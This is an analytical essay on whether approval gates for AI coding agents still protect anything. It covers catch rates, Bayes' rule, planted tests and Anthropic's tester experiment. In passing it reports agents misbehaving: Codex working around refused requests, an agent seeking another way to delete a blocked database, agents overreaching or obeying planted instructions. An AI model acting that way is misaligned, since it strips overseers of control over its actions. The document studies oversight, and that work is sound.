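# Do approval gates for AI agents become bureaucracy? Measuring the confidence they add against the delay

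## What an approval gate is and when it becomes bureaucracy

An approval gate is a point where an AI system must wait for permission before it acts. Companies use these gates for AI systems that run commands, edit files, change live services or spend money, so that someone can stop a harmful step before it takes effect. The gates delay work, and people who answer many requests tend to stop reading them. Companies therefore have to measure a particular gate to find out whether it still protects anything.

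Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts a case from the company's internal log of incidents with Claude Code, its coding assistant. A programmer tells the assistant to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and old ones pile up on the programmer's machine and on the server that the whole team shares. The assistant lists the branches on the server, picks out those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. The programmer may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and colleagues may still need the ones on the server. The software could hold the command until the programmer clicks "allow" or "deny".

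The assistant is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. The language model at its core cannot delete anything by itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in the terminal", and an ordinary program around the model executes the request and returns the result. The approval gate is part of that program. Before executing a call, the program checks whether calls of that kind need permission and, if so, waits for a decision from a person or a second AI model. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes the usual approach as classifying each proposed action and pausing the risky ones for human review.

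The approver cannot tell from the command's text alone whether this deletion is dangerous. A dangerous action is one that a careful, informed approver would refuse, and the same command would be safe if the programmer wanted the server cleaned and the team had finished with those branches. The approver should refuse a dangerous action whatever caused the agent to attempt it. Anthropic lists four causes: the agent takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, it misjudges how far an action reaches, it follows instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or it pursues a goal of its own.

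A refusal stops one tool call but leaves the agent running. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while, Codex stopped sending requests and continued the work another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits the refusals were meant to set.

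### Four forms of gate

Gates differ in how much work one decision lets through. A permission prompt lets through a single action. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval at this level in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. They note that one task, such as reworking an application's login code, can set off dozens of prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Codex instead works inside a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network, and requests approval when an action would exceed those limits.

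Plan approval covers a whole course of action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and the software normally blocks edits until the user accepts it. The user then chooses whether to check each edit by hand or let the agent proceed under automatic review. An approver can object more easily to "delete every old branch on the server" than to the fortieth of forty delete commands. But the approver has accepted a description, and the agent may depart from it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that several judged the finished work by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

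A pull request is a proposed code change, which reviewers check before it is merged into the shared code. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub, the largest host of such reviews, bars self-approval. Its *Review output from Copilot* warns users that their own approval of a change by its Copilot agent will not count, so another reviewer must approve it. That reviewer can be an AI if the repository uses a setting, off by default, that counts an AI reviewer's approval towards the required number, which GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

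Release sign-off is the widest form of approval gate. A manager, a senior engineer or a committee (often called a change approval board) decides whether a set of finished changes may go live, and one decision can approve weeks of work. Amazon moved in this direction after a failure that lost it orders and involved advice an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company then added senior-engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes.

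All four forms hold something back until somebody decides, but much of what people do to oversee agents does not. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers set limits beforehand, plan jointly with the agent, occasionally watch it live, and above all review its output afterwards. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of practitioners said they check the result once the agent has finished.

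Late review is enough when somebody can undo the action. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit files in the working folder without prompts and leaves the user to inspect the differences later, which is reasonable when version control can restore the old text. But if the agent deletes the team's branches, a reviewer who finds out the next morning can recover them only if someone kept a copy. Pull request review is a gate for the merge, since nothing enters the shared code without it, but it happens after the agent has run whatever commands it used while writing the change.

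### Counting 1,000 requests

In an invented example, 1,000 requests reach a gate in a month, and someone later works out which of them were dangerous.

| | Stopped | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe requests | 22 | 968 | 990 |
| All requests | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of requests that are dangerous, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the gate stops, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-block rate is the share of safe requests that the gate stops, here 22 of 990, or 2.2%. The approval rate is the share of all requests that get through, here 97%. Engineers who build automatic approvers call the false-block rate the false-positive rate, and they call the share of dangerous requests that get through, here 20%, the false-negative rate.

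The table leaves out two quantities. The first is coverage, the share of actions meant to pass the gate that actually do. The table counts only requests that reached the gate, so it omits actions that bypassed it because a user had granted a standing permission or switched the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. If coverage were 75%, and dangerous actions bypassed the gate as often as safe ones, a gate that catches 80% of the dangerous actions that reach it would stop only 60% of all dangerous actions (0.75 × 0.80).

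A gate can also review every request and still miss harmful actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that can replace the person as approver in Codex, and notes that this agent evaluates only requests to cross a sandbox boundary. If the sandbox already permits a harmful action, the agent doesn't review it.

Delay is the time between when the agent is ready to act and when it is allowed to. It includes the minutes or hours a request sits unnoticed and the time someone spends reading it. At 30 seconds each, the 1,000 requests in the table would delay the agent by more than eight hours.

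### A definition that can fail a test

A gate has become bureaucracy when it still takes time and leaves a record, but its decisions no longer depend on what is submitted. Such a gate stops the same share of dangerous requests as safe ones, so its catch rate equals its false-block rate, and both equal one minus its approval rate.

An approver who refuses 30 of the 1,000 requests at random stops, on average, 0.3 of the ten dangerous ones. The catch rate falls from 80% to 3%, but the approval rate is still 97% and the log contains as many refusals as before, so neither reveals the drop. An approver who allows every request also meets the definition, as does one who refuses every request.

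An approver's decisions have to depend on how dangerous a request is, not just on some feature of the submission. For example, an approver might refuse every request that lacks a ticket number. Unless dangerous requests lack ticket numbers more often than safe ones, this approver will refuse both at the same rate.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, and interprets the 97% as a sign that many people approve reflexively. The approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, because if only 1% of requests should be refused, a perfect approver would still approve 99%. An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%.

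Users ordinarily refuse 3% of prompts, so the testers' 13.6% catch rate suggests that content still made some difference to the decision, though not much. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different people, the testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result while moving its customers away from manual prompts. Even so, 13.6% is much nearer to the random approver's 3% than to the 80% in the table. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of practitioners said that they approve requests by default, which fits the definition outright.

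A gate can be slow without being bureaucracy. When GitHub's Copilot agent proposes a change, a person must by default approve the automated workflows that build and test it, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says that this slows the feedback loop and that administrators can turn the approval off. But they can't judge from the delay alone whether the approval works. A gate that catches only 3% of dangerous requests is bureaucracy even if it clears each request in two seconds, while one that takes four hours per request but catches eight in ten dangerous ones is just slow.

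The slow gate and the empty gate need different repairs. More approvers or fewer requests may fix the slow gate, and removing it would give up real protection. Speeding up the empty gate saves time without changing its catch rate. Removing it loses little except the record of approvals, and an automatic log of the agent's actions would be a more accurate record because it doesn't imply that anyone judged them. Even an empty gate delays the agent, which gives other people time to notice trouble, but a timer could provide the same delay.

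### Whether people can do the job

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, doubts that people can keep such a gate working for long. He told The Register that people who must repeatedly approve or reject an agent's actions start by doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He compares them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day. After weeks of false alarms, they become less disciplined about responding, nothing bad happens, and this becomes normal. Eventually, someone misses a real alarm.

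Brandwine would rather have what he calls "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, the logs show on whose behalf it acted, and the person who deployed it is responsible for an outage even if nobody approved the step that caused it. Fixed prohibitions on destructive actions, a ceiling on each agent's privileges, and narrower permissions generated for each task are there to prevent damage. The prohibitions matter most in a case like the deleted branches, because knowing who is responsible does not restore lost work. He also thinks that refusing an action without explanation achieves little. An agent blocked from deleting a database as part of an upgrade will look for another way to delete it, and Amazon has had much better results from telling the agent why the action is prohibited.

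His argument is more against constant approval than against approval itself. Amazon's own advice to AWS customers, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, agrees that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping. It recommends pausing the agent only where human judgment "actually changes the outcome", which is close to the definition above. It also warns against showing reviewers a proposed action without the reasoning, the data or the possible consequences. The programmer who sees only a delete command lacks this information, and showing the date and author of the last work on each branch would help them decide.

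In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) accept that overseers get worse at the task, but they blame how companies now design and deploy agents and argue that developers and deployers can fix it. Both sides therefore expect the catch rate of a busy human gate to fall, but they disagree about how far redesign can restore it. Although this question is unresolved, the EU's AI Act already requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

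## How much an approval should raise confidence

A company can't tell whether its gate has got worse, or whether a redesign has restored it, unless it wrote down beforehand what the gate should achieve. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, calls human approval a common safeguard for agents and "one of the least measured". Part of the problem is that "more confidence in the agent" is a reasonable goal, but no result could show that a gate had failed to meet it.

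### A claim that can fail

Suppose an agent maintains a company's customer database. The team that runs it could replace "more confidence" with this claim:

> From January to March, the gate will stop at least 80% of the requests to delete or overwrite customer records that the database's owner would have refused. It will stop at most 2% of the requests the owner would have allowed. At least 95% of the agent's deletions and overwrites will go through the gate.

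If the owner later reviews the quarter's requests and finds that the gate stopped only half of those she would have refused, the claim was false.

The team has to specify the harm because approvers recognise some harms much more easily than others. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 plays, they missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that wipes a disk, and 35.0% of the commands that reached beyond the task, such as one that prints the stored keys to a cloud account. A team that tested its approvers only with disk-wiping commands would greatly overestimate how well they protect its keys.

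The team also has to decide in advance which requests count as dangerous. Otherwise, it can excuse each miss by deciding afterwards that the request was fine. The game's most divisive command printed the user's shell settings file, and 45.9% of players approved it. The command is harmless if the user keeps no secrets in that file, as is true of many programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) distinguishes whether the user's task required an action from whether the user wanted the agent to take it without asking. These standards can conflict, since a user who requested a ride to the airport may still want the agent to ask before paying for it.

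The period has to be long enough to include both tired and fresh approvers and enough dangerous requests. If the agent makes 10,000 requests in the quarter and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, there are only ten cases to test the claim. A gate that catches 60% of dangerous requests on average would still stop eight or more of the ten about one time in six, meeting the 80% target by luck. Planted tests, which are harmless imitations of dangerous requests, can provide more cases.

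### Why the approval rate misleads

Many teams already have an approval rate in their logs, and it looks like evidence. It is the sum of two parts:

approval rate = (share of requests that are safe × share of safe requests approved) + (share of requests that are dangerous × share of dangerous requests approved)

The log contains only the overall approval rate, which can be the same for a perfect approver and a random one. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect approver allows the 970 safe requests and stops the other 30, for an approval rate of 97%. The random approver from the earlier example also approves 97% of requests, but lets through about 29 of the 30 dangerous ones.

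When dangerous requests are rarer, the approval rate depends even less on how well the approver catches them. If 1 in 1,000 requests is dangerous, replacing an approver who catches none of them with one who catches them all would lower the approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point. An ordinary change in the agent's workload could easily hide that difference. Anthropic put the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts at 93% in one article and 97% in a later one. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests worth refusing. Either change would have raised the rate.

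The number of refusals doesn't show whether an approver refuses the right actions, because one that refused at random could produce the same number. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included a refusal by the automatic approver, which Anthropic presents as "evidence it's doing real work".

The catch rate alone is no better, because an approver can reach 100% by refusing everything. In the browser game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

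### The measure that Bayes' rule gives

The team wants to know how much more likely an approved action is to be safe than one that nobody has checked. In the earlier table of 1,000 requests to one gate, 990 were safe and 10 were dangerous, so the odds that a request was safe were 99 to 1 before review. The approver let through 968 safe requests and 2 dangerous ones, which raised the odds to 484 to 1 among approved requests, an increase by a factor of about 4.9.

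Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result for any gate. In the notation below, P means probability and the vertical bar means "given that". The probability that an approved action is safe is

P(safe | approved) = P(approved | safe) × P(safe) ÷ P(approved)

and the probability that an approved action is dangerous is

P(dangerous | approved) = P(approved | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(approved)

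Dividing the equation for safe actions by the one for dangerous actions turns the probabilities into odds, and P(approved) cancels:

odds of safe after approval = odds of safe before approval × [P(approved | safe) ÷ P(approved | dangerous)]

The approval rate, P(approved), drops out of the calculation, so it can't show how much an approval should raise confidence. That depends on the fraction in square brackets, called a likelihood ratio, which a team can calculate as (1 − false-block rate) ÷ (1 − catch rate). If an approver passes safe and dangerous requests equally often, the ratio is 1 and an approval carries no information, which makes the gate bureaucratic in the sense defined earlier.

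Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is dangerous, so the odds that a request is safe are 999 to 1 before approval. If people approve 97% of safe requests and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies those odds by 0.97 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.12, raising them to about 1,122 to 1. The risk that an approved action is dangerous falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,120. An approver that passes 99.6% of safe requests and 11% of dangerous ones multiplies the odds by about 9, which lowers the risk to about 1 in 9,000. Even this approver would stop four or five safe requests for every dangerous one it stops, because safe requests are so much more common.

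These inputs come from different datasets and only illustrate the method. The 97% is ordinary Claude Code users' approval rate for all prompts, while the 86.4% comes from the paid testers described earlier. The 99.6% describes how Anthropic's automatic approver handled Anthropic employees' work, and the 11% is that approver's miss rate on the commands planted for the testers. Dangerous requests are so rare that the approval rate for all prompts is close to the rate for safe ones, but mixing different people and tasks could change the result a great deal. The automatic approver missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Using that miss rate instead of 11% gives a factor of about 6. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which would put the factor between about 3 and 11.

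The factor grows slowly at first and then steeply, as the following figures show for a gate that stops 1% of safe requests.

| Catch rate | Factor | Remaining risk, from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 in 98,900 |

A gate that misses half of the dangerous requests can at best double the odds that an approved request is safe, even if it never blocks a safe one. The factor also doesn't measure how much the gate hinders the agent's work. An approver who refuses 99% of dangerous requests and 90% of safe ones has a factor of 10, about the same as the gate in the 90% row, but would stop the agent from doing almost anything. This is why the database team's claim also limits the false-block rate.

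### What real approvers add

Yan's experiment measured how often the same people approved actions that a task required and actions that went beyond it (overreach). In one condition, 34 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. They decided whether to allow each of its 18 actions, of which 11 were required and 7 were overreach. They approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreach, so a required action was about 2.3 times as likely to be approved. Overreach made up 39% of the requests and 21% of the approvals.

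That average covers very different actions. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88.2% of the time, but a public post saying the user was travelling only 20.6% of the time. Relative to the required actions, the factor is 1.07 for the call and 4.6 for the post. Many people would welcome the call, so its low factor isn't a serious problem. But it shows why a team shouldn't use a factor measured on mild overreach to judge how well approval protects against serious harm.

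An attentive approver can still have a factor of 1 if the request omits the facts that matter. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a settings file in the project. In one project it removes only the build folder, and in another it removes the source code and its whole history. An approver who sees only the command has no basis for answering differently in the two cases.

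To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and gave each a safe twin, with the same request and command but a harmless tool behind it. Automatic approvers that judged by the text blocked both the dangerous commands and their safe twins. The researchers' system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command with the network cut off. A language model then reads a short report of what the command did and decides whether to keep or undo the result. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% with six existing systems. Caper also blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. If we use the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm as an estimate of the miss rate, Caper's factor is about 13. The twins make this a hard test for text-based approvers, which would do better where the wording of a command reveals the danger.

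The factor can drop below 1. In the browser game, 64.7% of players approved a script called "analyze" that sent project data to an outside server, although the agent's log just above the prompt showed what the script did. Only 55% approved a harmless command that deleted old build output. At a gate that received just these two commands, an approval would be a reason to trust the action less. The pair is extreme because it was picked from the game's most-missed threats and most-blocked safe commands, but it shows how much a frightening or familiar name can mislead people.

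### Measured and felt confidence

A gate also affects felt confidence, which is how safe people believe the agent is because the gate is there. Measured confidence comes from the factor, once a team has estimated both approval rates from tests or checked requests. Ordinary use does little to bring the two closer. If 1 in 1,000 requests should be refused, someone who approves everything without reading is right 999 times in 1,000, and may take that for a good record.

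In Yan's experiment, participants' sense of control did not reliably reflect how much overreach they blocked. One group approved every action, another had a model that handled some actions and referred the rest to them, and a third wrote standing rules in advance, such as "always ask before spending money". The rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. Yet all three groups reported high control, and their ratings of control, understanding and willingness to use the assistant did not differ reliably. They gave these ratings before the software showed them a list of what the assistant had done. With 34 to 44 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference in the ratings.

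Older forecasting experiments suggest why a weak gate might reassure people as much as a strong one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people to predict students' test scores and let them choose between a statistical model's forecasts and their own. When participants could not alter the model's forecasts, 47% chose the model. Letting them adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles raised that share to 71%, and letting them adjust by only 2 percentiles raised it almost as much, to 68%.

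In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues had some people use a model's forecasts unchanged in the first round and let others adjust them. For the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to rely entirely on the model, compared with 12% of those who had not. Having some control at first made people more willing to rely on the model, which helped them because it forecast better than they did. An allow-or-deny button may have the same effect on people who supervise agents, but the extra trust helps only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

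Being able to correct a system can lower people's trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people correct the boxes that an image-recognition system drew around objects. They trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. The effect disappeared when the corrections were a matter of opinion, such as which words best indicate a text's topic. In that task, participants even thought the system was improving, although its accuracy never changed. Approvers who keep finding obvious errors may therefore become warier of an agent. At most gates, though, nearly every request is safe, and an approver who has stopped reading will not find the errors that do occur.

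People who feel confident may then give the agent more access. An interviewee discussing the energy industry in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted humans in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. That is sensible if the confidence comes from measurement. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so some of them had replaced approval with live supervision. They may also have learned, correctly, that the agent was reliable on their kind of work. Together, these figures and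 the experiments make it plausible that an empty gate causes people to grant more access, but they don't show that it does.

A team that overestimates its gate's catch rate can end up with more dangerous actions than it had without the gate. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests a month and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, so that without a gate it takes a dangerous action every two months on average. A gate that catches 13.6% of them stretches the interval to about ten weeks. The team believes the gate catches nine in ten, so it gives the agent four times as much work. A dangerous action now gets through about every two and a half weeks. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the team could have increased the agent's work by only 16% before dangerous actions became as frequent as they were without the gate. With a catch rate of 89%, it could have increased the work ninefold. Both limits assume that the new work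 is no more likely to be dangerous and that its accidents do no more damage, which is optimistic if the agent has moved from a test system to the live customer database.

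## Testing how many dangerous actions a gate catches

The team that runs the customer database should measure its gate's catch rate before it gives the agent more work. Planted tests are the strongest method, because the team writes the dangerous requests and knows how many the approvers should have refused. A careful second review of a random sample of approved requests uses real cases, but it relies on the second reviewer's judgment and usually finds very few misses. The team could also switch the gate off at random for some low-risk actions and compare the damage with and without it, but this takes tens of thousands of actions. Counting incidents before and after the gate was introduced is the weakest method, because the agent and its work also change during that time.

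### Planted tests at airports

Airport screeners look at thousands of harmless bags and hardly ever see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a system that adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added a threat. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture. The system records whether the screener caught each added threat.

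*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the auditor's item.

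The scores were still too high. Screeners found a smaller share of the auditors' items (79%) than of the projected ones, and the researchers warn against expecting a screener who spots 90% of the pictures to spot 90% of real threats. Some pictures are easy to spot because they look artificial. In an earlier study they cite, screeners judged about a third of one airport's images unrealistic. Planted commands probably have the same weakness, so a team can use them to compare approvers or months but should treat the catch rate itself as an optimistic estimate.

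Tests also become less useful over time. At the European airport, the average score rose over the four years, and the scores became a poorer measure of which screeners were good and which were bad. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned the pictures, and the data could not separate the two. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images once the average approaches 90%. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may also replace images that screeners nearly always spot, and it re-examines those they often miss in case they are unrealistically hard.

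The same audit found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no results from projected images in 2013. The TSA said staff had switched the projection off for an extended period because the software on new X-ray machines was incompatible with it. The TSA had no process for checking that every airport sent in its results. An update to an agent's software could disable planted tests in the same way, so a company should track how many tests reached approvers each week as well as how many they caught.

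Who runs the tests also matters. HSToday, a trade publication, reported on a later audit of two TSA offices that ran covert tests. The inspection office's new process had produced sound results, but the other office, whose officials tested their own airports, could not ensure the quality of its results. A company would be wise to have someone outside the approving team write and schedule the planted requests.

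### Running a planted test

Suppose the database team wants to test its claim that the gate catches at least 80% of dangerous actions. A colleague writes the test cases, starting from past accidents and requests the owner has turned down. Each case should fit what the agent is doing at the time. For example, if the agent is removing duplicate records, a planted request might delete every record with a blank email field. The owner confirms in advance that she would refuse it.

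The cases need to vary in difficulty, because difficulty can affect the score more than the approvers do. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied ten fake phishing emails that a San Diego health system sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked the link in one about vacation policy. A team that changes its mix of cases between quarters can't compare the catch rates from those quarters.

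Some dangerous requests look routine. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command is a malicious program that steals data. Requests like this are worth planting in a test, but if the approval prompt shows only the command, an approver may miss the danger because the prompt gives too little information, not because they were careless.

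The team can also measure the false-block rate by planting safe requests that resemble the dangerous ones, or by having the owner check the ordinary requests that approvers refused.

To make a test harmless, the program changes only the text on the approver's screen. It must not run the planted command, even if the approver approves it. It holds the agent's real request during the test and shows it afterwards, as the airport system does with the bag. If the approver refuses the planted command, the program must not pass that refusal to the agent, which might change its plan as if its real request had been refused. The planted command should name a database that doesn't exist, in case an approver copies it into a terminal.

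Approvers should know that tests happen but not when. The health system's employees knew that phishing simulations took place and had been assured that the results would not affect their employment. A computer can schedule the tests at random so that approvers can't predict them. The tests should also be far enough apart that one doesn't alert people to the next. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in code that an agent wrote for 36 programmers. Some defects made the automatic checks fail, and others passed them. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that passed the checks if they came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 if a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that closely spaced tests partly measure the alertness caused by the previous one.

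For the same reason, tests should be rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. So a training day on which half the requests are dangerous would make approvers look much better than they are. If the database team plants 100 tests among the 10,000 requests it handles in a quarter, the rate is 1%, at the low end of the 1% to 4% that airports use.

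The tests should cover every approver, early and late parts of working sessions, and busy and quiet hours. A team that tests only the first few requests of the day will miss any later decline in the catch rate. Yan took a similar precaution in the study of a simulated personal assistant by using two action orders, neither of which bunched the overreaching requests at the end.

Scoring is simple if the team has decided beforehand how to count awkward cases, such as an approver who asks a colleague or lets the request expire. The team should report the catch rate separately for each kind of danger and for early and late requests. Asking approvers how sure they are can't replace measuring the catch rate. In the programming study, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect unfixed.

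After each planted request, the program should reveal that it was a test. Otherwise someone who refused it may report an attack, and someone who allowed it may think they have deleted customer records. The message probably won't teach them much. At the health system, employees who clicked a fake link saw a training page, but over the eight months the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of an untrained control group. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. The program also shouldn't announce that an ordinary request is not a test. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who learn that a bag contains no projected threat may wrongly assume it contains no threat.

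Testing a gate can change how many dangerous actions it catches. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays through the session, each containing a T and followed by feedback, students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. When there were two possible targets, students improved mainly at finding the one that appeared more often in the extra displays. A further experiment suggested that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, not just by giving feedback.

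A catch rate measured with planted tests therefore describes the gate while those tests are running, and it may fall if the team stops them. The improvement may also be limited to the kinds of action the team plants. Approvers who keep seeing planted mass deletions may get better at spotting those but no better at noticing a request that copies the customer list to an outside server.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

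The 13.6% catch rate given earlier comes from a test Anthropic published in August 2026, probably the largest to plant dangerous commands among those a coding agent asks people to approve. A research vendor recruited the 1,053 paid testers, who knew the test only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a dangerous command in place of its real text. The dangerous command never ran.

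Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%, while the testers blocked 143. Both caught 137 of the commands, auto mode alone caught 800, and the testers alone caught 6.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't plausibly explain a split of 800 to 6. The table also shows that these testers would have added little to the check. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%. Stopping every command that either the tester or the check refused would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

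Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Repetition may have worn down their attention. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, the late group would contain more careless people, which would explain part of the decline.

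The article does not give the number of testers in each group either. If only 100 saw the command late, sampling error would put their catch rate between about 2% and 11%, still well below 17%. So the drop is probably real, though its size and cause are less certain. For a company whose developers answer hundreds of prompts a day, 5% may be a better guide than the average of 13.6%.

### How far the result reaches

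Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has more reason to publish a favourable result than an unfavourable one, and it can choose test commands that its product handles well. Both would make the check look better than it is in use. The check did somewhat worse on the 52 real cases of overstepping described earlier, catching 83% of them. Choosing clearly dangerous commands doesn't explain the people's low score, because it should have helped them too.

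The testers had no code of their own at stake, which probably lowered their catch rate, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. On balance, developers protecting their own projects would probably refuse more than 13.6%.

They might not refuse much more. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about their use of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

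Each tester saw only one planted command, so no earlier test had put them on guard. In this respect the experiment resembles ordinary work, where dangerous requests are rare, and its catch rate is probably lower than a company would get from repeated tests. But with only one command per person, we can't tell whether every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of refusing or one tester in seven was careful and would have refused every time. In the second case, a company could greatly improve its gate by finding the careful people and making them the approvers.

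The article also doesn't report how often the same testers refused safe prompts. The earlier comparison with ordinary users, who refuse 3% of prompts, assumed that the testers were no more likely to refuse safe prompts. If they refused 10% of them, perhaps because they were suspicious of the exercise, the danger of the command hardly affected their decisions.

People caught much more in the other tests described earlier, with rates of 59.6% for overreach in Yan's study and 88.3% for obviously destructive commands in the browser game. The game's players were looking for threats, and Yan's participants met overreach in more than a third of the requests. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and met a single dangerous command among many routine ones. The people, commands and screens also differed, so it's impossible to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap. Because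 human catch rates ranged from 13.6% to 88.3%, a company needs to test its own gate.

### How many tests are enough

Even a well-designed test gives an uncertain answer, because the approvers might have happened to do better or worse than usual. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this error could be. A method that produces such intervals will capture the true rate about 95% of the time. For a catch rate p measured on n tests, the usual approximation is

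p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 143 refusals in 1,053 tests, p is 0.136 and the standard error is about 0.0106, so the interval runs from about 12% to 16%. This interval accounts only for sampling error. If working on unfamiliar code halved the testers' catch rate, the interval would be centered on the wrong value, and its width would not reflect that error.

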